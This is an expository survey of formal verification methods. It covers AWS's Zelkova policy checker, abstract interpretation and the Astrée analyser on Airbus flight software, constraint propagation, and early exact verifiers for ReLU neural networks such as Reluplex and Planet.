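The policy language can compare numbers but cannot add them, so the weakness described above does not arise. Most of the difficulty comes from text patterns with wildcards, which make the problem PSPACE-complete, a class believed to be harder than NP-complete. In practice, Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2018 Amazon's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world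 security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, one of the solvers behind Amazon's policy analysis, now handles about a billion calls a day, including calls for other purposes. When a check for public access times out, Amazon treats the data as public. This may lock out legitimate users, but Amazon never counts an undecided query as proof that the data is private.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk by practitioners who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for such policies. A simple text search would indeed flag the "everyone" in policy Y. But Backes and colleagues describe two message-queue policies that both appear to accept messages from a single source and differ only in the prefix "ForAllValues" on one condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages.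 A text search would catch this only if the person who wrote it already knew about that rule.

Zelkova's proofs cover one policy at a time, while real access decisions often depend on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose own policy permits reading a folder that belongs to another account. The folder's policy names the user's account but not the user. The account can pass its access on, so Amazon's system grants the request. Checking each policy separately with Zelkova and joining the results with "and" would wrongly show that the user has no access, which is the dangerous kind of error for a security tool.

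Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of how the policies interact, with Zelkova as a component. Internal teams now send it about two million requests a week, and it answers 99 percent of them within 349 milliseconds. To check that the model matches the software that makes the decisions, they ran both on about 1,500 generated combinations of policies. The two agreed every time, and the tests exposed two cases that Amazon's documentation did not capture. The solver's answers are proofs about the model, but the evidence that the model matches the deployed software comes from testing.

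## Abstract interpretation, from 1977, and how it describes the other two methods

An integer program or a constraint problem starts from a finite list of variables and conditions, but a program with a loop has no such list, because the number of passes may be unknown and each pass can produce new values. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that every automatic tool therefore needs a person's help, handles only some programs, or sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

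Patrick and Radhia Cousot accepted the last of these. In *Abstract interpretation* (1977), they set out a general theory of how to approximate what a program can do without missing any possible behavior. They presented it as a single account of program analyses that had seemed unrelated, and other researchers later extended it to constraint solvers and SMT solvers.

### Sets of states and the shapes that enclose them

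A program's state consists of the values of all its variables and its current position in the code. Each position has a set of states that some run can reach. A line never divides by zero if no state in its set has a zero divisor. Computing these sets exactly is impossible in general, so an analyser replaces them with simpler descriptions from a family called an abstract domain. The simplest numerical domain gives each variable an interval.

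Two maps connect sets with descriptions. Concretisation, written γ, turns a description into the set of all states that fit it. Abstraction, written α, turns a set into its most precise description. For an integer variable and S = {1, 2, 5}, α(S) is [1, 5], and γ([1, 5]) is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The values 3 and 4 are the price of the simpler description. Descriptions have an order: a ⊑ b means that a is at least as precise as b. The two maps fit together if

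α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

Some domains have no α. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, since cutting off a corner can always give a smaller one. Analyses over such domains use only γ.

Each operation f of the program also needs a transfer function f♯, which works on descriptions. It is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)),

which means that every state f can produce from a state in γ(a) fits the new description. For intervals, [a, b] + [c, d] becomes [a + c, b + d], and a ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. A test such as x < 100 cuts the interval for x. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both, which is called their join and written ⊔. Joining [0, 1] and [5, 6] gives [0, 6] and adds everything in between.

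Any sequence of sound transfer functions is also sound, so the designer only has to prove each operation sound once to cover every program built from those operations. Urban and Miné call this soundness by construction, but add that people usually write these proofs by hand, so the proofs or the analyser's code may still contain mistakes.

### Loops and widening

Take a program that sets an integer x to 0 and then adds 3 for as long as x is below 100. When the program reaches the loop's test, x can be 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 102. An interval I that covers all these values and adds as few others as possible is the smallest solution of

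I = [0, 0] ⊔ ((I ∩ (−∞, 99]) + 3).

The right side means that x either has its starting value or is the result of adding 3 to an earlier value of at most 99. A solution is a fixed point, which means that putting I into the right side gives I back. The obvious way to find one is to start from [0, 0] and apply the right side repeatedly, which gives [0, 3], [0, 6] and finally [0, 102] after 34 rounds. With a limit of a million instead of 100, this would take over 300,000 rounds, and without a limit it would never end.

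The Cousots' remedy is widening, an operation that deliberately overestimates. Its result must enclose both the old description and the new one, and repeated widening must settle after finitely many steps. The standard widening for intervals removes any bound that has just moved.

| Step | Interval for x at the test |
|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] |
| One pass through the loop | [0, 3] |
| Widening: the upper limit moved, so remove it | [0, ∞) |
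| Another pass, to check | [0, 102], which lies inside [0, ∞) |
| Narrowing: keep the tighter result | [0, 102] |
| After the loop, where x ≥ 100 | [100, 102] |

The check in the fourth row is a proof by induction. The starting value lies in [0, ∞), and any pass through the loop that starts with a value in this interval also ends with one, so the value stays in the interval after any number of passes. Any interval with these two properties is a loop invariant, even if it is not the smallest one. Narrowing then tightens the invariant while keeping it sound.

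The analysis proves that x is at most 102 after the loop, but it cannot rule out 101. Since x is always 102 at that point, a warning about 101 would be a false alarm.

### What a box leaves out

A feedforward network has no loops, so interval analysis needs only one pass and no widening. In the running example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 2], so the sum y lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove the property y ≤ 2.5, even though the property holds.

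Each transfer function here is as precise as an interval allows, so the error comes from combining them. The box for h1 and h2 includes the point (2, 2), which would require x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both to equal 2, and so x1 = 2, which is outside the input range. A box records the range of each variable but no relation between variables, so the analysis loses the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. The interval domain can represent the true range of y, [0, 2], but not the relation between h1 and h2 needed to derive it.

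Relational domains keep some of the information about how variables relate to each other. Octagons, which Antoine Miné developed, add limits on sums and differences of two variables. Polyhedra allow any linear inequality.

| Domain | Inequalities | Number for n variables | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | a ≤ X ≤ b | 2n | 4 |
| Octagons | also ±X ± Y ≤ c | 2n² | 2 |
| Polyhedra | any linear ones | no fixed limit | 2 |

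The octagon proof treats the two states of each ReLU as the branches of an "if". h1 − x2 equals x1 when the first ReLU is active and −x2 when it is inactive. Both are at most 1, so the join keeps the constraint h1 − x2 ≤ 1. The second ReLU gives h2 + x2 ≤ 1 in the same way. These two inequalities are the cuts that would have made branching unnecessary in the integer program, and adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

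Octagons work here because all the weights are 1 or −1. With x1 + 0.5·x2 in the first ReLU, the corresponding inequality would be h1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 1, which a polyhedron can represent but an octagon cannot. But polyhedra take far more computation. The usual algorithms keep a list of corners as well as a list of inequalities, and a box in 30 variables has 60 sides but over a billion corners. Since 2018, researchers have designed domains for networks to try to find a better compromise between precision and computation.

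### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

The Cousots and their colleagues began building the analyser Astrée in Paris in November 2001. It showed that abstract interpretation can work on large programs. Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, numbers too large for their type, and access beyond the end of an array. The definition of C already implies that programs should not make these errors, so nobody has to write a specification.

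Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe using abstract interpretation on a control program of 132,000 lines with about 10,000 global variables. One program in the same family had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that any alarm on it was false and trace each one to an imprecision in the analysis. Their earlier analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the large program. The improved one raised 11, and only 3 on some versions. People have to examine each alarm, and Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a false alarm rate of 5 percent on a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of work.

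Much of the improvement came from better domains. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues describe a rate limiter, code whose output Y follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by at most 16 in each cycle. Y never leaves the input's range, but with intervals, each pass through the loop adds up to 16 to the possible range of Y, so no finite interval is stable. Octagons keep a relation between the previous output and the size of the change, which lets Astrée find that Y stays between −261 and 261. This is about twice the true range but narrow enough to rule out an overflow.

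Octagons also fail on digital filters. Each cycle of a filter slightly rotates and shrinks the set of possible values, so some corner of a box or octagon always sticks out of the old shape. An ellipse has no corners and can still contain all the values after each cycle, so the team added a domain of ellipses. Giving the analyser the correct output range would not have helped, because values that start in that interval can leave it after one pass, so it cannot serve as an invariant.

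Precise domains take too much computation to apply to all the variables of a large program at once. An octagon over 10,000 variables would need 200 million inequalities. Astrée instead forms small groups of variables that occur together in the code, about 2,600 groups averaging four variables each in the large program. Only 400 of these groups improved the result, and keeping just those cut the analysis time from 100 minutes to 40. The invariant of the program's main loop still filled a 4.5-megabyte text file.

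In November 2003 Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus used the tool on the A380's software before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. Cousot and colleagues report no false alarms on programs of up to 400,000 lines, the largest of which took almost 12 hours to analyze.

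These figures come from the tool's developers. In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe their work to eliminate alarms on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from one routine on which Astrée widened too early, which the engineers could not fix themselves. The developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then had Astrée analyse an interpolation routine separately for each value of a table index, which left 11. One of the 11 was a genuine error. The program tested two input registers and then divided by their sum, although the inputs could change between the test and the division. The engineers eventually brought the count to zero. They warn that any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again, so users need continuing support from the developers.

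Astrée's proof is also narrow, since a flight-control program that ignored the pilot and always returned 0 would pass. The proof relies on facts that the engineers supply, such as the range of each sensor input and the maximum number of cycles in the main loop. Within those limits, it accounts for rounding, because Astrée adds the largest possible rounding error to each arithmetic operation. Most integer-programming solvers, by contrast, accept small violations of their constraints.

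Urban and Miné write that by 2021 Astrée combined more than 40 domains and could handle programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. This success did not carry over automatically to other kinds of programs. *INS*, a project description from ANR, France's research funding agency, covers a successor to Astrée for concurrent programs. After four years of work, the successor could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, "albeit with many alarms".

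### Propagation as a descending fixed point

The interval limits in Astrée correspond exactly to those that a constraint solver tightens. Apt, in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation*, treats each propagation step as a function that may remove values from the variables' domains but never removes a solution. If the functions are also monotonic, meaning that smaller domains going in never give larger domains coming out, he proves that the domains shrink towards the same limit whatever order the functions run in, as long as the solver keeps applying each one. When the process ends, the limit is the largest set of domains that no step can reduce further. Apt proves the underlying theorem directly, but notes that it also follows from a more general result by the Cousots.

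In the example with four variables between 1 and 5, propagation therefore always leaves {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {2, 3}, whichever constraint the solver processes first. AC-3 and several other published algorithms need no separate proofs of correctness. But the theorem does not tighten the limit, and the value 2 remains in the first variable's domain in every order, although no solution contains it.

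Propagation corresponds to loop analysis but works in the opposite direction. A loop analysis starts with the initial states and adds more. Its early results, such as [0, 3] and [0, 6], are wrong because they leave out values that x reaches. The analysis must continue until it finds an invariant, which is why it needs widening. Propagation starts with all possible values and removes some. Every intermediate result is sound, so a solver can stop propagating at any time and guess. If a proof would take a thousand rounds of tightening, the solver can stop after ten and lose only precision. Within program analysis, narrowing is the technique most similar to propagation, since it also tightens a description that is already sound.

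Propagation can also improve a program analysis. Lemerre and Bardin (2017), in *Abstract Interpretation using a Language of Symbolic Approximation*, built an analyser that carries facts backwards through a whole program. In their example, the program computes the absolute value of x with an "if" and later continues only if the result is at most 8. A plain interval analysis would tighten the limits of the result but not those of x. Their analyser goes back through both branches of the "if" and limits x to between −8 and 8.

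But it describes values by formulas, and Lemerre and Bardin argue that widening works poorly on formulas. If a loop doubles x on each pass, the value x0 becomes x0 + x0 after one pass, which could equally come from a loop that adds x0 each time. Infinitely many rules fit these first two values, so a widening based only on them can't determine which rule the loop follows. Their analyser uses the body of the loop instead.

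### Clause learning as approximation from inside

D'Silva, Haller and Kroening argued in 2012 that satisfiability solvers are also static analysers. While a Boolean solver runs, each variable is true, false or unassigned. This partial assignment describes a set of complete assignments, just as a box describes a set of points. Unit propagation is a sound step on these descriptions, and a conflict means the described set contains no solution.

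The descriptions also lose information in the way boxes do. No assignment satisfies the four clauses

p ∨ q,
p ∨ ¬q,
¬p ∨ q,
¬p ∨ ¬q,

but unit propagation deduces nothing from them, because every clause has two open literals. No partial assignment can express "p or q". The solver has to guess. If it sets p to true, the last two clauses conflict, and it learns ¬p. The first two clauses then conflict as well, and the verdict is unsat.

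The analogy needs a second kind of approximation to cover clause learning. The clause ¬s ∨ v, from the longer example of clause learning, rules out every assignment with s true and v false, because all of them fail. These assignments form a region inside the set of failures, and the larger the region, the more useful the clause. The region is an under-approximation of the set, whereas an abstract domain normally provides over-approximations, which enclose a set from outside. A set has only one smallest box around it but can have several largest boxes inside it. Similarly, the same conflict also yields p ∨ v ∨ w, and neither clause implies the other. The solver has to choose between them without an equivalent of α to determine the choice.

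*Modular Constraint Solver Cooperation via Abstract Interpretation* (Talbot, Monfroy and Truchet, 2020) cites two results that extend the correspondence to SMT. The first is that the Nelson-Oppen scheme, the standard way for SMT solvers to combine theories, is a case of what the Cousots called a reduced product, in which two domains describe the same states and each tightens the other. Astrée combines intervals and octagons in this way. The second, a 2014 framework by D'Silva and colleagues, describes the whole search of an SMT solver as a fixed-point computation over abstract domains. Talbot and colleagues considered this framework mostly theoretical and little tested in practice.

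### A constraint solver that takes any domain

Talbot and colleagues went further and, following work by Marie Pelleau and others in 2013, built constraint solvers directly on abstract domains. Their procedure works with any domain that can tighten, test and split a description:

1. Tighten the description by propagation.
2. If every point in it satisfies the constraints, keep it. If no point can, discard it.
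3. Otherwise split it and repeat the procedure on each part.

In the running example, boxes and splitting are enough to prove the property, even if the solver computes limits only forward, from the inputs to the output. On a strip of the square where x2 lies between a and b, h1 is at most 1 + b and h2 is at most 1 − a, so y is at most 2 + (b − a).

| Strips | Width of each in x2 | Upper bound on y |
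|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Four boxes are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. Proving y ≤ 2.001 by repeated halving would take 2,048 boxes, and no finite number would prove y ≤ 2. The integer program obtained the exact maximum from five linear programs because it split on the states of the ReLUs, and the network is linear once those states are fixed. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of ten inputs into four parts gives over a million boxes.

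An analyser can also use a box to prove that a property fails, if it checks the lower limit of y. For x1 between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLU outputs are at least 0.8, so y is at least 1.6 and every point in the box is a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5. A box that the search simply could not rule out may contain no counterexamples, because all its apparent violations may be false solutions. Talbot and colleagues distinguish descriptions that enclose all solutions from those that contain only solutions.

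They tested their solvers on scheduling problems and found them competitive with established ones. A scheduling problem has a fixed list of constraints, so the experiments give little evidence about programs. In *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation*, Apt likewise simplifies the theory by considering only propagation that always terminates. Analysing an unbounded loop still needs widening or some other way to find an invariant.

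### Linear bounds and the role of the objective

The linear relaxation of an integer program fits the same description. It is a polyhedron that contains every solution of the program and some points that are not solutions. A program analyser computes a new shape after each operation, and the number of corners or inequalities can grow exponentially. A linear-programming solver instead keeps all the variables and inequalities and finds only the maximum of one expression, without computing the shape of the output set. This takes polynomial time.

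Cutting planes also fit, since Apt's examples of a propagation step include rounding down the right side of a combined inequality, as in Gomory's method. However, Apt's theorem about order assumes a fixed set of monotonic steps, and a solver that designs each cut to remove the current fractional optimum does not use such a set.

The objective fits Apt's framework less well. A step in that framework must never lose a solution, but branch and bound discards any subproblem that cannot beat the best solution so far, even if it contains many solutions. Adding the condition that y must exceed the best value found can repair this, but that condition changes during the search, so the search order affects what the solver discards. An enclosure such as [0, 4] also provides only a dual bound of 4, while an optimiser reports both a bound and an input that shows how close to it the output can get.

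Tobias Achterberg combined constraint solving and integer programming in SCIP, a solver he began in the 2000s. It handles what he called constraint integer programs, which may contain constraints of any kind, provided that fixing the integer variables leaves a linear program. At each subproblem, SCIP can propagate limits, solve the relaxation and learn from conflicts.

In the running example, propagation alone takes about a thousand rounds to prove y ≤ 2.001. But the first round shows that both ReLUs are active, and a single linear program can then finish the proof.

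In theory, such combinations are sound because if each component keeps every real solution, so does any mixture of them. The theory does not predict which mixture will be fast, so that has to be measured in experiments.

In *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Urban applies all three methods to the same question, whether a network's output is always positive. SMT solvers and integer programs give a definite answer if they have enough time, while a static analyser can finish quickly without answering the question.

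| | Integer programming | Constraint solving | Abstract interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | linear inequalities and 0/1 variables | sets of possible values, clauses and arithmetic constraints | shapes from a chosen domain |
| Inference step | bound from the linear relaxation | propagation | transfer functions, with widening at loops |
| Way of refining | branching and cuts | guesses and learned clauses | a more precise domain, or separate cases |
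| When inconclusive | a gap between the best value found and the bound | unknown | an alarm that may be false |

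## The first exact checks of neural networks, 2010 to 2019

A trained feedforward network has no loops, so a finite list of constraints describes it completely, and a constraint solver can in principle check it. Researchers began trying this around 2001. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits Zakrzewski with the first method, which covered simple networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output). According to Leofante and colleagues, verification became a practical possibility only in 2010.

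### A robot arm and three hidden units

In that year Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, checked a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from six joint angles. They wanted to prove that the prediction always stays within a safe range. The hidden units used a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which linear constraints cannot describe exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced it with a looser description that linear constraints can express. One can, for instance, cut the range of z into steps of width 1 and record, for z between 0 and 1, only that the output lies between 0.5 and 0.732. Their procedure then runs in a loop:

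1. A solver called HySAT looks for a violation in the looser network. If there is none, the real network is safe, because the looser one allows every output the real one can produce.
2. If HySAT finds a violation, run the real network on the same input. If the output is unsafe there too, the input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise the violation is a false alarm. Make the description finer and go back to step 1.

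*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post on the method, notes that step 3 does not use the particular false alarm to decide where to refine. A fixed parameter determines how much finer the description becomes, and a cautious choice means many rounds of refinement. Pulina and Tacchella did add the false alarms to the training data, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

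The network had three hidden units and was trained on 141 examples. By 2012 the same researchers had reached about 20 hidden units. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) cites a later attempt in which a successor of HySAT had difficulty with only 26 nodes. The blog post also questions the property, since a program can keep any output within a fixed range by replacing values outside it with the nearest permitted one. This would not work for the aircraft networks, where the permitted advisories depend on the situation.

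Later research on sigmoid networks includes *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), which uses another successor of HySAT. ReLU networks avoid this kind of false alarm, because linear constraints can describe them exactly.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

A general SMT solver treats each ReLU as an "or" between two cases and may have to try every combination. Katz and colleagues avoided much of this by changing the simplex method. When simplex looks for a solution to linear constraints, it keeps all equations true but lets variables temporarily go outside their limits, and then corrects them one at a time. Reluplex is equally lenient with ReLUs. Each ReLU has two variables, z for its argument and h for its output, and h may differ from max(0, z) until the search ends. The search runs as follows:

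1. If a variable is outside its limits, move it back and adjust others so that the equations stay true. If no other variable has room to move, this case has no solution.
2. If all variables are within their limits but some ReLU has h ≠ max(0, z), repair it by changing either z or h. Then return to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split into two cases, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each.
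4. If nothing needs correcting, the current values are a real solution and the verdict is sat. If every case fails, the verdict is unsat.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five by experiment. Any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, because a network has finitely many ReLUs to split.

Suppose the property of the running example were y < 1.5. Reluplex would look for an input with y ≥ 1.5, starting with every variable at 0. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. One possible search is:

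| Change | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 does not match z1 |
| Raise z1 by raising x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 does not match z2 |
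| Lower z2, keeping z1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | nothing |

The point (0.75, 0.75) is a counterexample, and the search found it without splitting. The three equations hold in every row, but the intermediate rows don't correspond to any real run of the network.

To prove that no counterexample exists, Reluplex also tightens limits during the search. For the original query, y ≥ 2.5, the tightened limits imply that both ReLUs are active, and simplex then finds that no solution exists.

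Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general solvers on eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, the integer-programming solver, answered three within about a second and ran out of time on the rest.

The comparison favours Reluplex in some respects. All eight queries had solutions, so it tested whether the solvers could find inputs, not whether they could prove that none exist. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. The encoding for Gurobi used "a very large positive constant" for M, which makes the linear relaxation almost useless.

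### The collision-avoidance study

The main test of Reluplex was to check ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so not every property applies to every network.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
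| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory throughout a given region | 1 each | all hold | 5 to 50 hours each |
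| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | undecided | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

Property 3, the head-on case, took an average of 11 minutes per network. Overall, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 undecided.

Only some of the counterexamples revealed faults in the networks. Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour in the 35 failures of property 2 was acceptable. The property was mistaken because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8, however, was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the developers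 planned to retrain the network.

The search examined a tiny part of the 2^300 possible cases. Property 1 needed about 1.5 million splits, but they were nested only 47 deep on average. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often tightened the limits enough to settle all the others. Running time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. In a separate robustness test around one input, it took 6 seconds to rule out a perturbation of up to 0.01 and four hours to rule out one of up to 0.1.

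Rounding error can make these proofs unsound. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Others still build on the method. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image.

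### A linear approximation inside a Boolean solver

Ehlers published a different combination in the same year, in a tool called Planet. It gives the solver a linear approximation of the whole network before the search begins. If a ReLU's argument z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then its output satisfies

h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. They are equivalent to the big-M relaxation with the tightest constants, but have no 0/1 variable. A narrower range gives a smaller triangle, so Planet uses the approximation to narrow the ranges. It adds the negated property, solves two linear programs for each variable to find its new limits, computes smaller triangles from those limits, and repeats.

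In the running example this is enough for a proof. With z1 and z2 in [−2, 2], the triangles give y ≤ x1 + 2, as before. A violation needs y ≥ 2.5, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Since x2 is between −1 and 1, both z1 and z2 are then at least −0.5. The new triangles have the upper edge h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and adding the two gives

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. Planet would reach this verdict without choosing a state for either ReLU.

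When the approximation is too weak, a Boolean solver chooses ReLU states one at a time. After each choice, Planet runs fast interval propagation, which may fix the states of other ReLUs. It then solves a linear program, with triangle approximations for the undecided ReLUs, to test whether the chosen states are possible together. If they are not, the Boolean solver learns a clause that forbids the combination.

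Shorter clauses exclude more combinations, so a clause involving 5 of 100 ReLUs excludes 2^95 and is better than one involving 50, which excludes 2^50. To find the ReLUs responsible for a conflict, Planet allows each chosen state to be violated for a penalty and minimises the total penalty. It then makes the most violated state strict again and repeats the process until the program has no solution. The states made strict by then are enough to cause the conflict.

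Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical on their own. Both improved greatly when Ehlers gave them the linear constraints from Planet's relaxation of the network, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Ehlers attributes Gurobi's advantage to its highly optimised linear programming, so the test does not show which search strategy is better.

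Planet also handled a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes. In under two minutes, it proved that changing the inner pixels of one image of a "3" by up to 8 percent could not make the network classify the image as a "4". When the limit was raised to 12 percent, Planet found no answer in four hours.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

No complete verifier is likely to avoid all such failures. Katz and colleagues argued that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three literals. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

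The network has one input for each logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the formula has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives the output m. A fast verifier for networks would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

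The difficulty is that a network's inputs can also be fractions. Take again the four contradictory clauses p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. (Repeating a literal gives each clause a third one.) At p = q = ½, every clause still comes out as 1, and the network reports a solution that does not exist. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to each input to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it accepts every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with

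max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and required this to be 0 for every input. Katz and colleagues also repaired the construction in a later version of their paper.

NP-completeness also requires every sat verdict to have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample as this proof, but did not show that its coordinates can always have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and linear units the network has.

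Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains just as hard under other restrictions, both for networks with one hidden layer and one output and for networks whose weights take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative). An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks in which every hidden unit is a ReLU.

The theorem covers only the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to check, since a network built from a logic puzzle has little in common with one trained to recognise digits. The theorem also places no limit on sound but incomplete methods, which can be fast on every network because they may answer "unknown". It guarantees short proofs only for sat answers, so a proof that a property holds may have to be very long.

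### Counting the ReLUs that matter

Tjeng and colleagues had by then shown that an integer-programming verifier works well when few ReLUs are undecided. Before the search, their verifier computes limits on every ReLU's argument over the permitted changes to one image. These limits show that most ReLUs are stable. They can also show that a wrong label never gets the highest score, so the verifier can ignore that label.

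Computing the limits over all possible images, instead of only those close to the image being checked, raised the average time on one digit classifier from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Leaving out the quick first pass with interval arithmetic raised it from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. The table shows averages per image for digit classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out, of 9 | Time |
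|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different robustness bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long as the other because their developers trained them differently.

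For the small network in the second row, Tjeng and colleagues got a definite answer for every image in the test set, in about ten hours on eight processors. For 4.38 percent of the images, a permitted change (or no change at all) led to a wrong label, and they proved that no permitted change does so for the rest. A strong attack, which uses the network's gradients to search for counterexamples, had found errors for only 4.11 percent. With changes of up to 0.4, on a network trained for that level, the attack found errors for 39 percent of the images when the true figure was 49 percent, so an evaluation based on the attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

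On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They took the times for Reluplex from another group's paper instead of running Reluplex themselves. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs. The verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of the images, but the network was too inaccurate to be useful, misclassifying 73 percent of the photographs even without any changes. Today's verifiers are much faster than either tool.

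### The worst violation in a power grid

Because an integer program has an objective, it can also measure how badly a constraint can fail, which engineers often need to know.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed worst cases for neural networks that imitate an optimiser for electricity grids. The optimiser decides how much each power plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the grid's limits. A network can predict the optimiser's answer much faster, but the prediction may break a limit. The worst cases, taken over the whole range of inputs, were the largest violation of a constraint, the largest distance from the optimal decision, and the largest excess cost. They tested grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines, plants and consumers connect.

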